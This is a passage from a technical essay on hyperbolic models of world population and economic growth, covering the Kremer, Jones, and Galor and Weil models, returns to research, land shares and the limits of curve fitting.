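When few people can read, 1 − L is close to one and the model behaves as before. A growing surplus spreads literacy, and as L approaches one, population growth stops. Golosovsky finds that the model reproduces the rise and fall of population growth but not the path of the surplus. The surplus's growth rate peaked at about 4 per cent a year, when there were some three billion people, and then fell. In the second equation that rate is proportional to population, so it would now be about 11 per cent.

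### Why a very high R-squared proves little

Korotayev and Malkov support their approach with R², the usual measure of how much of the variation in the data a curve explains. It is one minus the sum of squared gaps between data and curve, divided by the sum of squared gaps between the data and their own average. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. They fitted simple and squared hyperbolas to Maddison's figures for 1 to 1973 CE:

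| Series | Curve | R² | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | simple hyperbola | 0.9991 | 2014 |
| Population | squared hyperbola | 0.9963 | 2065 |
| Output | simple hyperbola | 0.9956 | 1987 |
| Output | squared hyperbola | 0.9986 | 2006 |

All four R² values would be considered excellent in most fields, yet the explosion dates differ by 19 years for one series and 51 for the other. The squared hyperbola for output, which has the higher R², gives $4.4 billion for 1 CE, while Maddison's figure is $102.5 billion, 23 times as much. The simple hyperbola gives $115 billion. The squared hyperbola's error barely affects its R², because $98 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of output in 1973. When a series grows more than a hundredfold, its last few decades largely determine R², so a curve can fit the previous two thousand years very badly and still have a high R².

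The measure is also easy to score well on because it compares the curve with a flat line at the average. Any curve that stays low for centuries and then shoots up will easily fit better than a flat line. A fairer test would compare the curve with another rising curve. Korotayev and Malkov come closer to this by comparing two hyperbolas, but their results differ only in the third decimal place.

Their two-equation model fits 1 CE better than the squared hyperbola does, because it includes subsistence output, which was then 99 per cent of all output. They report an R² of 0.9986 for output and 0.992 for population. But the constants they print can't have produced that fit. Solving the equations with a = 0.000011383 and their starting values for 1 CE (230.82 million people and a surplus of $4.225) gives an explosion around 1600. Reducing a by a fifth would move the explosion to around 2000, so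 the printed value may be a slip.

The starting surplus is a bigger problem. It is the difference between Maddison's estimate of income in 1 CE, $444, and their own estimate of m, $440. Nobody knows average income in Roman times to within two dollars, yet a surplus of $2.20 instead of about $4 would delay the explosion by more than two centuries.

Plotting one rising series against another causes a similar problem. Yakovenko plots atmospheric carbon dioxide against population for 1700–2000 and finds an almost straight line, with carbon dioxide rising about 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. He takes this as support for his claim that fossil fuels made hyperbolic population growth possible. People did burn the fuel, but two quantities that both rose slowly and then quickly will lie near a straight line whether or not one made the other possible.

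### Recent fits

Yakovenko's 2025 paper, whose projected peak in 2030 came up earlier as an example, divides the past into four phases. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, he finds exponential growth, with population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. He then reverses the sign in the logistic equation, so that crowding speeds growth up:

dN/dt = (N/T)(1 + N/N_B).

Growth is nearly exponential while N is much smaller than N_B and hyperbolic once N is much larger. With T at 2,800 years and N_B at 390 million, the equation fits the data until about 1700, and population would explode in 3130. Around 1693 he switches to new constants, with T at 593 years and N_B at 443 million, which move the explosion to 2030. Without the switch, the equation would give about 0.8 billion people today. After 2000 he uses the rounded curve described earlier. The combined curve has seven fitted constants.

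World population is already slightly above that curve's peak of 8.23 billion and is growing by nearly 1 per cent a year, compared with about 0.3 per cent on the curve. Yakovenko accepts that the peak may come a decade or two later than 2030 but argues that this would hardly matter on the scale of human history. The United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues tested for a hyperbola more directly. If population grows hyperbolically, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at the explosion date. They plotted that quantity against time and found a straight line from about 1680 to 1966, heading for zero near 2026. After 1966, the line turns upwards, and population grows roughly in proportion to (t − 1919)^1.1, where t is the year. Under this formula the growth rate falls, but population has no ceiling. They repeatedly smoothed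 older estimates to get their 206 data points, so the line before about 1900 is straight partly because of the smoothing.

These formulas all describe today's population reasonably well, and by 2100 they are billions apart.

| Formula | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Yakovenko | about 3.5 billion |
| Kapitza, with a peak increase in 2007 | 10.8 billion |
| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, continued from 2024 | nearly 15 billion |

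Findings about the distant past also differ. Yakovenko finds steady exponential growth in the early Neolithic. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find acceleration until 5500 BCE, followed by nearly four thousand years of steady growth. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fits one hyperbola from 10,000 to 500 BCE. The findings are much closer for the period after 1700, when the population figures are more reliable. All three find hyperbolic growth in this period, but Nielsen ends it in 1950, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues around 1966, and Yakovenko around 2000.

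### With and without a ceiling

No one could have detected a ceiling on population from the record until growth broke from its earlier pattern, because the ceiling's early effect would have been too small. Suppose that population grows at the rate cN in one model and at the rate cN(1 − N/K) in another, with K at 12 billion. The ceiling lowers the growth rate by the fraction N/K, which was about 2 per cent in 1 CE, 5 per cent in 1700, 14 per cent in 1900 and 25 per cent in 1960. If population grew by 0.046 per cent a year between 1 and 1500 CE, the ceiling would have lowered that rate by about 0.001 percentage points. HYDE's error bands for population leave the rate uncertain over a range of nearly 0.2 percentage points.

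The two models differ even less in population than in growth rate, because a modeller chooses c separately for each curve. In the table, both curves pass through 600 million in 1700 and 1.65 billion in 1900, which requires c to be about 9 per cent larger in the model with a ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 12 billion | Difference | HYDE error band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 94 million | 89 million | 6% | ±75% |
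| 1800 | 880 million | 889 million | 1% | about ±15% |
| 1960 | 3.5 billion | 3.1 billion | 13% | about ±3% |
| 2000 | 13 billion | 5.7 billion | more than double | ±1% |

Up to 1900, the error bands are far wider than the gaps. The 13 per cent gap in 1960 is not decisive, because a demographer that year could have closed it by fitting a hyperbola through 600 million people in 1700 and the actual 3.0 billion in 1960. That curve is only about 5 per cent below the estimate for 1900, and it explodes in 2025, close to von Foerster's date. Like his curve, it stays close to the actual population until the late 1980s. The first clear sign that it was wrong was the growth rate, which should have risen to 2.2 per cent by 1980 and 4 per cent by 2000 but was falling from the end of the 1960s.

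So only observations after about 1960 reveal a ceiling, and they also count against this form of it. The growth rate cN(1 − N/K) is highest when population is half of K. The observed rate peaked when population was between 3 and 3.6 billion, which would put K at 6 to 7 billion, but population has already passed that. With K at 12 billion, the model matches population in 2000 and 2023 to within about 6 per cent, but its growth rate peaks around 2003, more than thirty years late. Golosovsky also notes that growth switched from rising to falling much more sharply than such equations allow, and that the growth of the surplus turned down at about the same time. He suspects an abrupt change in how societies worked and compares it to a phase transition in physics, but the comparison doesn't explain what changed.

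### A limit on people is not a limit on output

Output is population times income per person, so a ceiling on population limits output only if income per person is also bounded. In the literacy model, population N stops growing once everyone can read. The surplus still grows at the rate bN, which is now constant, so output grows exponentially forever.

Golosovsky suggests that before the 1960s most of the surplus went into supporting more people, and that since then more of it has gone into raising living standards. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* raises the possibility that the acceleration has moved from population to productivity. Income figures so far do not show this shift. But a model fitted only to population can't rule it out, and the formulas of Kapitza, Taagepera and Yakovenko do not include income.

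Output may have a ceiling of its own, but the data could not show it yet, much as population figures in Roman times could not have shown a ceiling on population. If the ceiling were 50 times today's output, a logistic slowdown would so far have reduced growth only from 3 per cent a year to 2.94 per cent. That difference would be too small to detect, because yearly growth varied by several percentage points between 1950 and 2019.

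Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues nonetheless treat human population as a model for the growth of AI and conclude that constraints on the system will prevent an explosion there too. This follows only if the same kind of constraint applies to AI. Population growth slowed because birth rates fell, and falling birth rates would not limit the number of machines.

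## Can the returns to research be separated from the effect of a growing population?

The scale exponent B measures the strength of the whole feedback loop between ideas, output and population. Someone forecasting an economy in which machines do the research needs only one part of that loop, the returns to research, r. The long record gives a value for B, but that value is consistent with many values of r.

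### How Malthusian conditions produce B

The derivation starts from the production function Y = A · K^a · L^b · X^c, in which c is the land share. Suppose that the amount of land is fixed and that people keep the stock of capital in proportion to output. With income per person at subsistence, output is proportional to population, and so is capital. Leaving out constants, the production function becomes

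L = A · L^(1−c), or A = L^c.

A 1 per cent rise in population leaves less land per person and lowers income per person by c per cent, where c is the land share, so technology has to improve by c per cent to make up for it. If the land share is a third, each 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people at the same income.

Technology grows as in the semi-endogenous model, except that the whole population takes the place of the researchers:

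growth rate of technology = d · L^λ / A^β.

Here d is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Replacing A with L^c turns the right-hand side into d · L^(λ−cβ). Population grows 1/c times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = (d/c) · L^(λ−cβ).

This is the accelerating equation g = s · y^B, with B = λ − cβ. The λ is there because more people find more ideas. The cβ is subtracted because a larger population also needs better technology to feed it, and better technology makes the next idea harder to find.

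Because r = λ/β, we can also write B = λ(1 − c/r), so growth accelerates only if r is greater than the land share c. If population doubles and stays there, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^r, and it must rise by a factor of 2^c to feed the extra people. When r is larger than c, the extra people find more than enough ideas to feed themselves, and population growth keeps accelerating.

### Which values of r fit the record?

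Roodman's fits give a B of 0.55 for world output and 0.56 for population. The derivation implies that the two should agree, though they would agree closely anyway, because the early output figures are mostly population figures. With a land share of a third, all these combinations of λ and β give a B of 0.55:

| λ | β | r | Technology growth after a century with no more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
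| 1 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.5% a year |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.9% a year |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 1.5% a year |
| 0.55 | 0 | no limit | 2% a year |

With a suitable choice of d, every row produces the same population history under Malthusian conditions. The last column shows what happens if the number of researchers stops rising when technology is growing at 2 per cent a year. Growth falls by about three-quarters in the first row and not at all in the last.

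Even with an exact count of people for every year since 10,000 BCE, a historian could calculate B and s but not λ, β or c. An exact output series would add nothing, because output is proportional to population. So λ, β and c are not identified, in Lewbel's sense.

The record does set a lower limit on r, though no upper limit, if λ is at most 1. Economists usually assume that it is, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Solving the formula for r gives λc/(λ − B), which is smallest when λ is 1. The lower limit is therefore c/(1 − B), or 0.74 in the example. Roodman's other fits to output have a B between 0.43 and 0.63, which puts the limit between 0.58 and 0.90.

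The limit would be lower if the rate of finding ideas rose more than in proportion to the number of people, as von Foerster's picture of humanity as a team might suggest. If λ were 1.5, r could be 0.53.

Kremer's estimate of B, 1.22, is harder to explain. B can exceed λ only if β is negative, which would mean new ideas get easier to find as technology advances. The B of 1 in his theory corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of zero.

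### Did income return to subsistence?

The derivation depends on Malthusian conditions, which Kremer assumed. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested them in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries. If the theory is right, a country with better technology or better land should have had more people per square kilometre but no higher income per person. Since a dense population might itself have improved technology, they needed a measure of technology that population in 1500 could not have affected. They used the number of years since most people in each country had taken up farming, because Diamond had described how an early start in farming gave societies a technological head start.

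Across 147 countries in 1500 CE, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with 1.09 per cent higher population density, and 1 per cent more productive land with 0.58 per cent higher density. These estimates control for latitude, access to water and differences between continents. Neither factor had a statistically significant effect on income per person, and the estimated effects on income were about a tenth as large as those on density.

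Some other advantage might have caused both early farming and dense population, so Ashraf and Galor used the number of domesticable wild species in each region to predict when farming began. In the 96 countries with the necessary data, the estimated effect of farming's age on density rose from 1.39 to 2.08 per cent. They also found that places whose technology advanced most between 1000 BCE and 1 CE gained more people over the next thousand years, but their incomes hardly changed.

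The historical figures are the test's weak point. The incomes come from Maddison, and the test would be circular if he had derived them from Malthusian assumptions about the past. He said he had not, and the results survived several checks. The test also uses McEvedy and Jones's population figures, for which circularity is harder to rule out.

England provides a test that depends much less on the compilers' guesses. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares the real wages of unskilled building workers with population, decade by decade, from 1250 to 1860. Between 1300 and 1450, plague cut the population by half and real wages rose. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen again. In 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If technology had improved much in those three centuries, the same number of people would have earned more.

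They measured how strongly population affected wages by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all the change between them. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. A 1 per cent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 per cent. After allowing for capital, this implies a land share of 0.54, well above the third in the example. The land share could be lower if land and labour are poor substitutes for each other.

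The other half of the Malthusian mechanism, in which higher income raises population, was much weaker. Assuming a constant number of working days per year, Bouscasse and colleagues found that a 1 per cent rise in income added 0.03 percentage points to population growth per decade, with a margin of error that includes zero. Allowing the number of days worked to change raised the estimate to 0.09 points and made it clearly positive. The first estimate implies that population took 354 years to recover half its losses after a plague, and the second implies 116 years.

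These responses are slow, but early population growth was even slower. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population grew by about 0.4 per cent per decade. To produce that growth, income had to be only about 5 per cent above the level at which population is constant on the larger estimate, and about 14 per cent above it on the smaller one. Between 1500 and 1820, population grew by about 3 per cent per decade, which would have required an income 40 per cent above that level on the larger estimate and nearly three times that level on the smaller one. If English families were typical, the subsistence assumption is a good approximation for the early millennia, when the population figures are least reliable, and a poor one after 1500.

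### Garfinkel's objection

Economists can estimate r from modern data because population no longer depends on food supply. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts r at about 0.32 for the American economy, less than half the lower limit of 0.74. The estimate comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. According to Roodman, that study used data for 1930–2015 and found a β of 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32 if λ is 1.

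With a land share of a third, B is then 1 − 3.1/3, or −0.03. Changing λ makes little difference if r stays at 0.32, because the sign of B depends only on whether r is larger than c. If B were −0.03, population growth would have slowed by about a sixth as the world went from four million people to a billion. In the usual estimates, growth sped up about sevenfold.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel raised this problem and found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data, and that the prediction depends on the estimation method.

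Roodman considers the conflict between falling returns to research and accelerating growth "somewhat more apparent than real". In his model, an economy with constant output is unstable unless β is 10 or more. The modern estimate is only about 4, even when he measures research spending in consumer prices, which suits his model better than Bloom's method of dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. But the threshold of 10 comes from the land share of a tenth in his example. With a land share of a third, the threshold falls to 3, and the modern estimates from both methods are above it.

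| Land share | Taken from | Lowest r if B is 0.55 | B if β is 3.1 and λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Roodman's example | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | farms in Hansen and Prescott's model | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.33 | the example above | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| 0.54 | England before 1760 | 1.2 | −0.67 |

The historical and modern estimates agree only if the land share was about 0.15, which seems too low for a farming economy. At that share, halving the population would raise wages by only 10 to 20 per cent. English real wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, and annual incomes rose by 70 per cent even though people worked fewer days.

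The conflict is much smaller for the period before industry. Garfinkel's regression on population data up to 1700 gave a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. If B was zero, r equaled the land share, and a land share of a third would put r almost exactly at the modern estimate. The same r could then explain both modern research and steady growth before 1700, but something else would have to explain why growth sped up afterwards.

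### Did the land share or the returns to research change?

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the land share in England fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860, because coal replaced energy that had come from the land. In 1560, coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales, and draught animals, human labour and firewood supplied nearly all the rest. By 1850, total energy use had risen 28-fold, and coal supplied more than nine-tenths of it.

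A fall of this size in the land share could have turned a steady economy into an accelerating one. With r at 0.32, the land share would have dropped below r at about the time the industrial revolution took hold, and B would have risen from −0.67 to 0.10. Growth would then have accelerated without any change in how hard ideas were to find. This fits Garfinkel's single transition better than it fits a long hyperbola.

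But the timing fits only partly. In England, sustained productivity growth began around 1600, at about 2 per cent per decade, and the estimates hold the land share constant until 1760. A later fall in that share could have helped speed up growth but could not have started it. It also had little time to affect growth through population, since birth rates in the richer countries began to fall only a few decades after 1860.

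Elsewhere, the records of wages and rents are often too poor for this kind of estimate. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, suggest another way to date the change. Their model has two techniques, like Hansen and Prescott's, and agriculture's share of employment falls at a constant rate, so recent figures are enough to work out when the change began. These dates are reliable only if the rate was in fact constant.

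The returns to research may have changed too, but the evidence is weaker. Jones chose a value equivalent to a β of about 0.5 for a simulation of growth since 25,000 BCE, as Roodman notes, while the modern estimate is 3.1. With λ at 1, a β of 0.5 gives an r of 2. Ideas getting harder to find does not by itself explain the gap between the two values of β, because a constant β already allows for that. For β to have risen, each gain would have to make the next one harder by more than it used to.

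The modern estimate of r might not apply to the past, because it measures paid research in a single country that also benefits from ideas found elsewhere. Before 1800, most improvements probably came from farmers and craftsmen who changed their methods as they worked, and nobody recorded how much effort they put in. These differences make it risky to assume that r has stayed the same, but they do not show whether it used to be higher or lower.

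### Population growth without new ideas

In the derivation, population grows only when technology improves. If usable land can also grow, the result becomes

population growth = technology growth / c + growth of usable land.

Garfinkel thinks that growth in farming societies probably came mainly from the conversion of land to farming, the spread and further evolution of crops and animals, the accumulation of farm capital such as draught animals, and small improvements that farmers discovered through practice. He guesses that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the variation in population before farming. He concludes that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation, though he describes his reading on the history of agriculture as shallow.

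Land conversion does not necessarily count against accelerating growth. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in population leads farmers to bring half a per cent more land of the same quality into use. A land share of a third then behaves like a share of a sixth. With the modern β of 3.1 and λ at 1, B would be 0.48, close to the fitted value. But farmers usually cultivate the best land first, so the effect would be smaller. The English land share already includes this effect, because it measures how far wages fell as a growing population moved on to poorer land.

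Gains that don't depend on population size cause a different problem. American crops reached the Old World after 1500, when world population was already large, so they make growth look more dependent on population size than it was. With round figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 200 million in 1 CE, 400 million in 1500 and a billion in 1820, comparing growth between the first two dates with growth between the last two gives a B of roughly 0.64. If half the growth after 1500 came from new crops and other gains that needed no new ideas, B falls to about 0.42. With a land share of a third, the lower limit on r then falls from 0.93 to 0.57. Garfinkel sees the crops as a one-off event, though he accepts that they could count as a result of technical progress, since ships had to reach the Americas first.

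Trade can also support more people with the same knowledge by letting regions specialise. Ashraf and Galor found that countries with more land near a coast or river had denser populations in 1500, even after allowing for how long they had farmed. Better access to water also helps ideas to spread, so this result does not separate the effect of trade from the effect of knowledge. The English productivity figures also combine gains from inventions with gains from trade, institutions and colonial exploitation.

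Population can also rise because subsistence income, m, falls. As in the formula for Kremer's regions, population is proportional to (A/m)^(1/c). Better hygiene, earlier marriage or less violence would lower m. With a land share of a third, a 10 per cent fall in m would eventually raise population by 37 per cent without any new ideas about production.

### Data that would separate the parameters

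To find λ and β separately, researchers need cases in which population and technology did not move together. A plague is one such case, because it kills people but leaves most knowledge intact. If population halves while the level of technology stays the same, the growth rate of technology should fall by half when λ is 1 and by about 40 per cent when λ is 0.75.

The Black Death halved England's population, but productivity there was growing too slowly to show which value of λ is right. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, world population growth between 1200 and 1500 implies productivity growth of about 0.4 per cent per decade. Halving the population would lower that to 0.2 per cent if λ is 1 and to 0.24 per cent if λ is 0.75. Their estimate of productivity growth before 1600 is zero, plus or minus about one percentage point, a margin 25 times the difference between the two predictions.

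England's later history shows why data from a single country are not enough to estimate λ. England's population and technology were about the same in 1630 as in 1300, yet productivity stagnated after 1300 and grew after 1630. The research equation, applied to England alone, predicts the same growth after both dates. By 1600 England could draw on ideas from a larger world population, and it also had printing, rising literacy and expanding trade, so researchers would first need to measure the flow of ideas from abroad.

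Isolated regions are a better source, because they received no such flow. Under Malthusian conditions, two regions with equally good land and the same population density have the same technology. If one has ten times as much land, it also has ten times as many people, and its population should grow 10^λ times as fast, which is 10 times if λ is 1 and 5.6 times if λ is 0.75. Kremer's ranking of five regions suggests that λ is above zero, but estimating it would require growth rates for each region at known densities. Radiocarbon dates from Australia and the Americas could in principle provide these, but regional populations swing so much within a century that each comparison would need many centuries of data.

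Combining the long record with modern research data would also separate λ from β, if r and the land share had stayed the same. With an r of 0.32, a B of 0.55 and a land share of 0.1, λ would be 0.8 and β 2.5. If the land share were a third instead, no positive λ would fit. The land share is therefore the most useful parameter to measure next, and the easiest, because measuring it takes only data on wages and population before and after a sudden loss of people. The English estimate comes from one epidemic, and most people in the ancient and medieval world farmed in other climates with other crops.

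## How can one theory fit all of history without predicting an explosion?

Under Malthusian conditions, extra output lets the population grow, and more people find more ideas, which raise output again. This feedback explains why growth accelerated for so long, but it also makes the accelerating equation explode. Since the late nineteenth century, parents in the richer countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose. Switching to another model in about 1880 would leave this change unexplained. Unified growth theory is an attempt to cover both periods with one set of equations, in which people with the same preferences first respond to growth by having more children and later by having fewer.

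Galor and Weil set out the central model of this kind in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2000). They divide history into three regimes.

| Regime | Technical progress | Population growth | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | very slow | very slow, higher when income is higher | roughly constant |
| Post-Malthusian | faster | rises as income rises | grows slowly |
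| Modern Growth | fast | falls as income rises | grows steadily |

In Europe, population growth took up about two-thirds of the growth in output between 1500 and 1820. Its share fell to 40 per cent between 1820 and 1870 and to 20 per cent between 1929 and 1990.

### Why parents choose fewer children

Galor and Weil's economy produces one good from labour and land:

Y = H^α · (A · X)^(1−α),

where H is the number of workers times the skill of each, A is technology, X is land and α is between zero and one. Because A multiplies X, better technology has the same effect as more land.

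Each person in the model has a single parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant. Parents divide their time between work and children. Every child takes up a fraction τ of a parent's time, plus a further fraction e for any schooling. Parents value their own consumption and the future earnings of all their children together, but they must first consume the subsistence amount m. The number of children per parent is then

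n = (1 − m/z) / (τ + e) while income is low,

n = γ / (τ + e) once income is high,

where z is what a parent could earn by working all the time and γ is the largest share of that time that parents are willing to give to children.

Suppose that γ is 30 per cent and τ is 15 per cent, and that nobody goes to school. Parents who could earn 18 per cent more than subsistence can spare 15 per cent of their time, which is enough for one child, and the population stays constant. Parents who could earn 43 per cent more than subsistence can spare 30 per cent and have two children. Beyond that point, parents with higher incomes don't have more children.

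Schooling depends on the pace of technical progress, g. The economist Theodore Schultz argued that children learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations, but that this knowledge loses value when methods change quickly, and school helps people cope. In the model, parents give their children no schooling while g is below a threshold, and above it they give them more as g rises. The well-off parents in the example have 1.5 children each instead of two if schooling takes up another 5 per cent of a parent's time per child, and one if it takes up another 15 per cent.

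The last equation makes technical progress depend on schooling and on population, L:

g = g(e, L).

Progress is faster when people are better educated and when there are more of them, though each further increase in education or population adds less. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile. Population still grows slowly, which gradually speeds up progress. Once the population is large enough, progress is fast enough that parents start to educate their children. Their education speeds up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable still.

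At first births rise because faster progress raises incomes, which lets parents spend more time on children. Once income is high enough that it no longer affects births, only the rising cost of schooling does, and births fall. Events in England followed the same order. Children born there in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of schooling and those born in 1852–56 averaged 5.2, but the birth rate did not peak until 1871.

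An economy with a medium-sized population can stay without schooling, but if it reaches a state with a lot of schooling and fast progress, it can stay there instead. Galor and Weil note that a lucky run of inventions could push such an economy into modern growth early, though they leave luck out of their analysis. With luck included, a smaller country could industrialise before a larger one, as Britain did before China.

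In the model, measured income per person unrealistically stays at subsistence until the middle regime ends, because parents spend all the gains on time with their children. Galor and Weil call this an artefact of their assumption that only parents' time goes into raising and teaching children. If parents paid for schools, measured income would rise.

### How growth settles down

If the population stops growing, schooling and technical progress both stay constant, and income per person grows at a steady rate. The model is pushed towards that state because a growing population speeds up progress, which leads parents to choose more schooling and fewer children. In a shrinking population, progress slows, schooling falls and births recover. Galor and Weil don't firmly predict whether population growth in the modern regime will end up zero, positive or negative. Progress would stay constant, keep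 speeding up or slow down, respectively.

Davidson points out that this feedback gives steady growth without a knife-edge condition, which few other endogenous growth models can do. He doesn't find it convincing as a forecast, because he trusts the United Nations' projection that fertility will keep falling. Recent experience doesn't support it either, since income growth in the leading economies seems to have slowed since about 2000 and their birth rates have mostly fallen further. But a period in the model lasts a generation, so the years since 2000 are a short test.

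### Where the theory matches an explosive model

In the Malthusian regime, e is zero and income per person is constant. Land per person shrinks exactly as fast as technology improves, so population grows at the same rate as technology:

growth rate of population = g(0, L).

If g(0, L) = s · L^B, this is the accelerating equation, so we could not distinguish the model from an explosive one using data from this regime alone.

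Limits on parents' time and the cost of schooling together prevent the explosion in the model. Because parents have only so much time, the population in the example can at most double each generation, however rich it is. This rules out an infinite population at a finite date, but growth could still accelerate, because with two children per parent forever, L and the rate of technical progress would both keep rising. Acceleration ends only if the cost of schooling brings births down to about one child per parent.

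### Jones's simulation from 25,000 BCE

Galor and Weil give no numbers for their model. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, put numbers on a related one and simulated population and income from 25,000 BCE onwards, in steps of 25 years. His production function gives land an exponent of a third and has no capital:

Y = A · L^(2/3) · X^(1/3).

New ideas come from researchers, R, who make up a share π of the workforce:

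new ideas per period = δ · R^0.75 · A^0.5.

The constant δ sets how productive researchers are. The share π is also the fraction of output that goes to inventors, and Jones treats it as a measure of how well property rights and other institutions reward invention.

In terms of the research equation used earlier, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so the returns to research, r, are 1.5. Under Malthusian conditions, B is then 0.75 − 0.5/3, or 0.58, close to the 0.55 and 0.56 that Roodman later estimated for output and population. World population grew by 2.1 per cent in 1968. If births had still responded to output as they did under Malthusian conditions, then with a B of 0.58 growth would have exploded about 82 years later, around 2050.

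Jones's people choose how much time to spend at work, which gives them consumption c, and how much to spend on children, which gives them births b. With his fitted numbers, they try to make

0.0156 · (c − 50)^0.186 / 0.186 + 0.984 · b^0.975 / 0.975

as large as possible, where $50 a year is the income at which everybody dies. A higher wage has two main effects. It makes subsistence cheaper to earn, which leaves more time for children, and it raises the value of the goods that parents give up for each hour with a child. The effect on subsistence is stronger for poor people and disappears as income rises, so births first rise and then fall. They fall only because the exponent on consumption, 0.186, is above zero, and Jones assumed that it was in order to get this result. Deaths fall steadily as income rises.

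He fitted the three numbers in this formula to six combinations of income and population growth:

| Income per person (1990 dollars) | Population growth to match | Growth under the fitted rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0% | −0.05% | rough guess |
| $948 | 0.82% | 1.05% | world, 1875–1900 |
| $2,792 | 2.02% | 1.79% | world, 1960s |
| $4,533 | 1.81% | 1.81% | world, 1980s |
| $20,000 | 0.70% | 0.77% | rough guess |
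| $50,000 | 0% | −0.04% | rough guess |

In the observed figures, population growth falls only between the 1960s and the 1980s. The later halt in population growth comes from the two guesses for rich societies.

### How well the simulation fits

Jones first ran the model with π fixed at half a per cent. It produced thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise around the time of the industrial revolution. The model matched the estimates of income per person well but consistently overestimated population.

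To match the population figures exactly, he let π take a different value in each interval between estimates. Where the recorded population grew too slowly even for a world without new ideas, he set π to zero and also lowered productivity. As he notes, the model then has roughly as many adjustable parameters as data points. The exact fit is therefore no evidence for the model, just as an exact fit was no evidence for technical progress with a separate rate in each period.

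The simulated incomes are a better test, because Jones did not adjust the model to match actual incomes. They rise from $270 in 25,000 BCE to only $298 in 1 CE, while population grows 50-fold, as Malthusian theory predicts. The later figures are too low. The simulation gives $603 for 1900, but Jones used $948 for the late nineteenth century. It gives $3,116 for 2000, but Maddison estimated $5,145 for 1992.

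The values of π are also hard to believe as history. They are zero from 500 BCE to 600 CE, from 1100 to 1500 and from 1600 to 1700, so the model produces no new ideas in the century of the telescope and Newton's *Principia*. Jones also has to lower productivity by 32 per cent for the fourteenth century. He reasonably explains the low productivity of 1100 to 1400 by the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, but these do not explain why invention would stop altogether.

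Between 5000 and 500 BCE, by contrast, π stays above zero and twice reaches nearly half a per cent, a level it did not regularly exceed until recent times. Jones connects this with the first cities, writing and the spread of metals. But π rises and falls with growth in Kremer's population series, which is little more than guesswork for most of those millennia, so any error in the series shows up in the simulation as a change in how well society rewarded inventors.

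### What set the date of the industrial revolution

In the exact version, π rises from 0.4 per cent in the nineteenth century to 5 per cent in the twentieth. Jones chose 5 per cent as a round figure somewhat above the roughly 3 per cent of output that advanced countries spend on research. He calculates that the world found about 29 times as many ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 1500 and 1900. The rise in π accounts for a factor of 6.3, the larger population for 2.8 and the ideas already found for 1.6.

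He then asked what would have happened if π had stayed at its nineteenth-century value, and found that an industrial revolution still comes, but more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution was inevitable but its date was not. The feedback between people and ideas can explain why growth would eventually take off, and better rewards for invention explain its timing.

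The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Nobody measured π before modern times, and Jones set it to whatever values made the model match population. Universal schooling, scientific method, cheaper communication and company laboratories would all have increased the number of ideas per person. The simulation cannot separate their effects from the effect of property rights, so the twelvefold rise shows only that the feedback loop alone was too weak to produce the twentieth century's growth.

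Whether an industrial revolution is "inevitable" also depends on the returns to research. In Jones's model, income per person can rise permanently only if technology improves faster than land per person shrinks. This requires r to be greater than the land share, which is also the condition for accelerating growth. With the modern estimate of 0.32 for r and a land share of a third, the model does not quite meet this condition. Technology would then improve and population would grow forever, but income would settle near subsistence and there would be no industrial revolution.

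### The same past with different futures

Jones tried several values for φ, the exponent on existing ideas in the equation above. With a high φ, the model could match ancient population growth only if people had spent as much as 5 per cent of output on invention in about 5000 BCE. He thought this implausible and chose 0.5. He found that changing φ within the range he considered made almost no difference to his results about the past.

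The value of φ greatly affects the model's forecasts. With φ at 0.5, world population levels off at a little over 25 billion in about 2100. With φ at zero, incomes rise more slowly, birth rates take longer to fall, and population passes 250 billion before it levels off. Jones calls the larger number implausible and says that nobody should take the model's forecasts seriously. The smaller number is also well above current projections. The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

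Long-run income growth depends on something even harder to observe, which is how many children people would want if their incomes were unlimited. Jones assumes that birth and death rates both fall towards zero as income grows, so population growth stops and income growth slowly fades to zero, although income keeps rising without limit. If population instead kept growing by 1 per cent a year, income per person would grow by about 1.2 per cent a year forever. Jones admits that one could argue for a positive birth rate at very high incomes. Historical data cannot settle the question because no society has ever been that rich.

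### Does the theory predict the fall in births?

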